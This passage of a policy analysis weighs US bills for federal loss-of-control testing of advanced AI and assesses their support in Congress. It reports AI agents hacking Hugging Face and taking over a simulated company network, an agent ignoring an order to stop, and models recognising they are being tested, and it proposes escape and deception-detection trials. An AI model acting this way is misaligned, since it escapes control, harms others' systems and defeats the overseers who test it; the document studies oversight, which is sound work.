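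Isolation does not require a weapons laboratory either. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its December test, Zero Energy, with the internet off. The simulated company network had strong defenses and no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. A setup error had given both models more access than AISI intended, so the result is somewhat less impressive than the scores suggest. Because the internet was off, the error spoiled part of the measurement but put no outsider at risk.

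Zero Energy measured hacking ability. Given its results, software defenses alone may not contain such a model, although the simulated company had no security staff and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection. Physical separation is more dependable, provided nobody connects the machine by mistake.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. To meet the Risk Evaluation Act's 90-day deadline, the Department of Energy could start with other organizations' tests, many of which AISI has published, but it would soon have to replace them.

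Even a perfectly contained test can miss behavior that appears later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most worrying behavior appeared only when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. Long tasks on connected networks are hard to reproduce in a brief review. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main form of control, which has to shift toward gradual release and continuous monitoring. A laboratory that examines a copy of the model in a locked room can't do that monitoring, so it would depend on reports from the company.

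### What secrecy protects and what it prevents

Some results are dangerous to publish. In one evaluation of Astra, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws. Publishing the details before the software's makers could fix the flaws would have helped criminals.

But such a danger often passes once users have installed the repair, and then there is little reason to keep the flaw secret. Classification tends to last much longer, and it is easier to classify a whole report than a single paragraph. AISI published its methods, failure rates and example scenarios in September, although readers couldn't reproduce everything because AISI used internal tools and had special access to the model.

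That openness helped AISI design its September test, which it based on incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had disclosed over the summer. If those reports had been secret, the researchers might not have known what to look for. Help Net Security quotes their conclusion that information from earlier incidents is "a valuable tool for assessing model behaviour".

Publication also lets others find mistakes. AISI found that early versions of its September test were less realistic and that its software sometimes missed passages in which Astra identified a simulation. It corrected these faults, and readers can judge whether the corrections were adequate. They can also see that the 29.2% comes from scenarios designed to provoke attacks. A member of Congress who received only the percentage in a classified briefing might mistake it for the rate in normal use.

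AISI plans to work with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on an independent review of its July incident. The Department of Energy could hold a similar review in secret by giving outside scientists security clearances. This would catch some errors, but the department would choose the reviewers.

A reasonable division would keep weights, unrepaired flaws and unused test tasks secret, and publish methods, numbers of runs, failure rates and test conditions. NNSA's work with Anthropic partly followed this approach, since it took place in a classified setting but the company could publish the classifier's accuracy. Government evaluators have an advantage where secret knowledge matters, as AISI has argued. But most loss-of-control tests involve little secret information, and classifying the whole program would lose more in openness than it would gain in security.

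### What would show that nuclear expertise transfers

The sponsors of the nuclear bill rely on the laboratories' experts, whose knowledge of weapons is undisputed. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether those experts, or their colleagues in computing and security, can recognize a deceptive model.

The best evidence would come from a blind trial. Researchers would prepare 20 models, train half of them to hide an ability or pursue a concealed aim, and ask a laboratory team to identify the altered ones. AISI reported that it has already run a similar exercise, an "auditing game" to compare 10 ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. A team that guessed on each model would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Teams from CAISI and AISI should examine the same models, because a good score at Los Alamos wouldn't be a reason to prefer the laboratory if CAISI did equally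 well with a much smaller staff.

The laboratory could also repeat a published evaluation, such as the September one, without help from AISI. Similar rates would show that its staff can run this kind of test. Finding a fault that AISI had missed, particularly in the realism of the simulation, would be even better.

Containment needs its own test. A model with Astra's hacking skills, running without its safeguards, would try to escape the laboratory's test environment while a separate team looked for ways out. Physical security alone would not be enough to pass, because the laboratory would also have to notice forbidden behavior as it happened, which AISI failed to do in July.

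If the laboratories passed only after hiring a new team of outside machine-learning researchers, that would count against them, because Commerce could hire such a team too and the department's nuclear experience would have added little beyond the facilities. The case for transfer would be much stronger if existing staff did well after a few months of training. Stormbreaker's team at Livermore would be a natural group to try first, since it already varies the conditions in which agents work and looks for the point at which they fail.

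## What the bills' progress shows about support in Congress

When Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, Axios took it as a sign of "bipartisan appetite" in Congress for dealing with AI's biggest risks, though the only evidence then was the two senators' support. Three more bills have followed in the House, each with sponsors from both parties. As of early December 2026, no committee seems to have acted on any of the four bills, and neither chamber seems to have voted on one.

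### Four signs of support

A bill is bipartisan when introduced if its sponsor has found one cosponsor from the other party, which takes little effort and commits nobody else. Cosponsors who join later are better evidence of support, because somebody had to persuade them and because party leaders and committee chairs can't stop a member from signing. But signing also takes little effort, and members sign many bills they never work for. When a committee approves a bill, the chair has given it scarce time and the members have taken a position on the text, but only a recorded floor vote shows the position of a whole chamber.

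| Bill | Introduced by both parties | Cosponsors added later | Committee action | Floor vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Yes, one senator from each | One Republican, in March 2026 | None known since referral to Senate Commerce | None known |
| ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) | Yes, one member from each | None by early August 2026 | None known since referral to House Science | None known |
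| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Yes, one member from each | At least one Democrat, in October 2026 | None known | None known |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes, three members from each | None by September 2026 | None known since referral to House Energy and Commerce and House Science | None known |

Senator Blackburn is the only cosponsor known to have joined the Risk Evaluation Act since it was introduced. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that, as chair of a Commerce Committee subcommittee, she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, unless the AI industry's opposition stopped it. Nine months later, the committee still does not seem to have considered the bill.

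The bill's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, are badly placed to advance it because neither sits on the committee considering it. Blackburn, a Republican, was the only one of the committee's 28 members who had cosponsored the bill, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a tracker page from mid-2026.

The House bills have gained few cosponsors since they were introduced. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists one cosponsor for the ATOMIC Act, a Democrat, who must be Sara Jacobs, who helped introduce the bill. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026) shows that Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined the kill switch bill on October 19. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, named six backers on the bill's first day, and the U.S. House of Representatives' record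 still listed the same six in September.

The four bills together have 14 known sponsors and cosponsors among the 535 members of Congress, seven from each party. The split is even partly because sponsors often recruit a partner from the other party before they introduce a bill. The total is a better guide to support, though it may be somewhat low because several of the counts are months old.

The FRONTIER Act may lose its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that he had not agreed to Lori Trahan's rewrite and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would change the rules on state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

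Committees can advance AI bills when their chairs want to. The House Science Committee cleared eleven AI bills in July, most of them taken from the June draft that also produced the FRONTIER Act. The ATOMIC Act reached that committee only at the end of July, so its lack of progress is weaker evidence of low support than the Risk Evaluation Act's 14 months in the Senate.

### From the July attack to the September letters

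All three House bills appeared between July 23 and July 27, 2026, days after the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack gave sponsors a much better argument for their bills, but work on the bills had begun earlier. The kill switch bill's text was written before the disclosure, and Obernolte and Trahan had been working on theirs for months.

A second warning came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was resigning because AI companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. This was probably the plan that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, which had still not become a public bill by December.

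Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI the same day. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* reported that Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. No law requires OpenAI to share this information, so Van Hollen asked it to do so voluntarily.

On September 15 Solender published a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act. They wrote that attacks by swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. The majority leader can bring a bill to the Senate floor without committee approval. But the act has only three known supporters, and leaders rarely give floor time to a bill with so few.

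Ten House members wrote to House leaders on the same date, asking them to take up legislation on AI oversight "immediately". The signers were seven Democrats and three Republicans, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They complained that OpenAI took about a week to notice that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and argued that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to report.

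Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. He then cancelled the last day of votes before the recess. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX" on September 14.

Not all Republican leaders agreed with them. Thune, who controlled the Senate's schedule, told reporters that same Monday that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats and still stay ahead in the AI race, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan. But he was working on a different bill from the one Hawley and Blumenthal wanted him to bring up.

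Solender observed that Congress now passes big bipartisan laws mainly after crises, as it did with the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws after the pandemic and the attack of January 6, 2021. The events of September 2026 were a modest crisis by that standard, because they led members to write letters and open inquiries but did not lead to a vote.

### A hearing about rogue agents

A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on September 30 about AI agents that attack computer systems. Hawley chaired it, and Blumenthal used it to urge support for their bill, the Risk Evaluation Act. The hearing does not count as committee action on the bill, because it was about the problem in general and the Senate had referred the bill on the day of its introduction to the Commerce Committee, where Homeland Security has no power to amend or approve it.

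Hawley spent the hearing on liability. He had just announced a bill to make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quoted his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and wanted to talk instead about holding companies accountable. A member can therefore be a leading supporter of loss-of-control testing without accepting the more extreme predictions about misaligned AI.

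The other Republicans were much less interested in binding rules. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody of Florida was somewhat closer to Hawley, asking witnesses about options for incident reporting and information sharing. The Democrats wanted mandatory standards and reviews. One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, recommended requiring evaluations during development and internal use, where the Risk Evaluation Act is weakest, but no senator is known to have turned that into an amendment.

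### The defense bill

The annual defense authorization act was the most promising quick way to enact a testing program at the Department of Energy. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, points out that presidents find must-pass bills hard to veto. However, he suggests using one to fund CAISI, not a program at the department.

The House passed its version of the fiscal year 2027 defense policy bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. It includes a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The program would presumably cover an incident in which an agent in a military supply office ignored an order to stop. It would not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because it applies to the department's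 own systems. Companies would not have to submit models for testing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the FY 2027 NDAA in June by 18 votes to 9. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes a plan for the Defense Department to adopt AI agents more widely, but no program to test commercial models for loss of control. The bill then stalled on the floor for reasons unrelated to AI. On July 14 a motion to begin debate got 50 votes, ten short of the 60 it needed, because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the amount of spending.

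Timing partly explains why nobody attached the House AI bills to the defense bill. The FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill came out the day after the House passed its defense bill, and the ATOMIC Act came out four days later. But the Risk Evaluation Act had been available for almost ten months.

Lawmakers did try to use the defense bill for another AI measure. In November members of both parties circulated language, drawn from four bills, to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions to the final text. Lau and colleagues report no similar effort for testing. The final text was still open at the start of December, so somebody could still add a testing provision. Even so, the chip campaign shows what members do when an AI measure matters to them and they have a bill that is likely to pass.

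### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, including the independents who caucus with them, and at least 259 in the House. Lau and colleagues counted 173 Republicans in the House, which leaves three seats undecided.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 56 | At least 259 |
| Votes to pass a contested bill | 60 to end debate | 218 |
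| Republicans needed | 4 | 0 |
| Votes to override a veto | 67 | 290 |
| Republicans needed | 11 | 31 |

These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one, except in an ordinary House vote, where Democrats could still pass a bill if 41 of their members voted no. If Democrats won all three undecided House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 31 to override a veto.

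Needing only four Republicans to end debate on a bill is a large improvement for Democrats, who needed 13 in the outgoing Senate, where Republicans have 53 seats. Four is plausible for some kind of AI bill, since Wiblin already counts Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans leading the push for action. The Risk Evaluation Act has only two known Republican supporters, Hawley and Blackburn. Even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need two more Republicans to end debate, or nine more to override a veto.

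A veto is likely to decide the outcome because Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules. An override would require votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans and about 18% of House Republicans. Six House Republicans are known to have sponsored one of the three bills or signed the September letter. If all six return in January, supporters would need 25 more.

All four bills will expire on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. If the sponsors reintroduce them, every cosponsor will have to sign on again. Hawley will also be in the minority, so he will lose control of the subcommittee through which he called the September hearing.

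The new majority may not help the Risk Evaluation Act, which would put testing in the Energy Department. The act would probably go back to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose likely chair, Maria Cantwell, has backed a bill to give CAISI a permanent role and has her own framework for catastrophic risks. The committee also oversees the Commerce Department, so its members have a reason to prefer testing there.

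Other Democrats have different priorities. On November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He called for a strong system of third-party evaluation, action on cyber and biological risks, and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He did not mention a federal testing program or the Energy Department. On December 1 Democrats reelected Schumer as leader. He had organized a bipartisan AI working group, but Congress did little to follow up on its 2024 report.

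House members from both parties also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and more than two dozen members have joined. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, who cosponsored the kill switch bill. The caucus plans to write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using its contacts in industry and intelligence to explain the incident to Congress. A caucus can't approve legislation, and members can join without agreeing on any bill. But it has attracted more members of Congress than all four bills combined, and a group that already meets can recruit cosponsors quickly.

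### What voters told pollsters

Over half the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote, according to Lau and colleagues. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter angry about a data center's effect on her electricity bill would give the same answer as one who feared that AI agents would escape human control. The result is therefore poor evidence of concern about loss of control.

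Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, and nearly the same share of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He also says 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters or give the exact questions, and the wording could matter a great deal. People asked whether to "keep" safety rules may assume that such rules already exist, and "safety" could also mean protecting children or personal data.

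These results make it hard to argue that Republican voters are forcing their representatives to oppose oversight. They do not show that voters want this kind of testing, because no question mentions testing, deception or a government department. It would be more useful to ask voters, "Should companies have to let the federal government test their most powerful AI systems for attempts to deceive or escape human control, even if this delays new products?" and then ask those who say yes whether Energy, Commerce or a new agency should run the tests. Most people probably have no opinion on the second question. If a poll confirmed this, Congress would know it could choose the agency without much worry about voters.

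### Three explanations

Supporters of the bills would say that members of both parties want oversight, and that Johnson and Trump have blocked it. There is good evidence that they have. Johnson closed the House while its members were asking for votes, and Republicans had little reason to spend effort on a bill Trump would not sign.

Congressional leaders can block votes on a bill, but they can't stop members from cosponsoring it. Some Republicans may agree with Hawley but keep quiet to avoid a fight with the president, as Wiblin suspects. Democrats don't have that worry, yet in mid-2026 Blumenthal was the only one of 47 who had signed on to the Risk Evaluation Act. Sponsors sometimes limit new cosponsors to keep the parties balanced, but once Blackburn joined, the bill had two Republicans and one Democrat, so there was room for another Democrat. Support for this bill was evidently weak before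 any leader had to block it, although more senators may have signed on since the summer.

A cynic would say that the sponsors introduced these bills to get credit with worried voters and have no plan to pass them. The short cosponsor lists fit this view. So does Hawley's switch from demanding a vote on testing to promoting a liability bill two weeks later, though he may simply have thought liability was easier to pass.

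Some Republicans took political risks on this issue, which suggests that they wanted more than credit. Roll Call described Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick signed the House letter dated the day after Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. Members who only wanted credit could have chosen a safer subject, such as chip sales to China, on which their leaders agreed with them.

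The remaining explanation is that members agree on oversight but not on which agency should do it. The House letter is good evidence for this. Its signers included Obernolte and Trahan, who want Commerce in charge; Ted Lieu, who chose Homeland Security; and Jacobs, who chose Energy's nuclear weapons agency. They could all sign because the letter did not name an agency. Meanwhile, the Senate's main negotiators, including Cruz, were drafting a plan to give the role to Commerce, and a bill to give it to Energy remained in the committee he chairs.

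Few members, if any, openly object to giving the testing to the Energy Department. Members argue more about whether to have binding rules at all and whether federal law should override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan both chose the Commerce Department but may still disagree over the rewrite. Disagreement about the agency probably explains why senators who favor government testing did not join Hawley and Blumenthal, but settling it would not win over Republicans like Scott and Ernst, who put competition with China first.

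Support for AI oversight is narrower when it comes to misaligned AI. Most members who spoke in September were reacting to hacking, and many of the remedies they proposed would apply equally to AI used as a tool by criminals. Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps kill switches could win support from large majorities in both parties, but he does not list compulsory testing for loss of control.

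### What would tell them apart

Johnson will no longer control the House in the next Congress, which removes one obstacle to the bills. If leaders were blocking bills that many members wanted, the reintroduced House bills should gain dozens of cosponsors within months, many of them Republicans, and committees should start amending them. If only the same few members sign on and Democratic chairs don't take up the bills either, the better explanation is that members backed them mainly to take a public position.

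Two recorded Senate votes would show how much the choice of agency affects support. One would be on an amendment that requires developers to submit to loss-of-control testing and lets the president choose the department, and the other would be on a version that names the Department of Energy. If 62 senators voted for the first and 45 for the second, the choice of agency would be the main obstacle. If only 45 voted for the first, agreeing on an agency would not be enough to pass the requirement.

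Trump's likely veto makes even these votes harder to interpret. A senator who expects a veto can please worried voters by voting for testing, confident that no company in his state will ever have to comply. It would be much stronger evidence of support if Republicans voted to override the veto, or if negotiators from both parties refused to finish a defense bill without a testing requirement.
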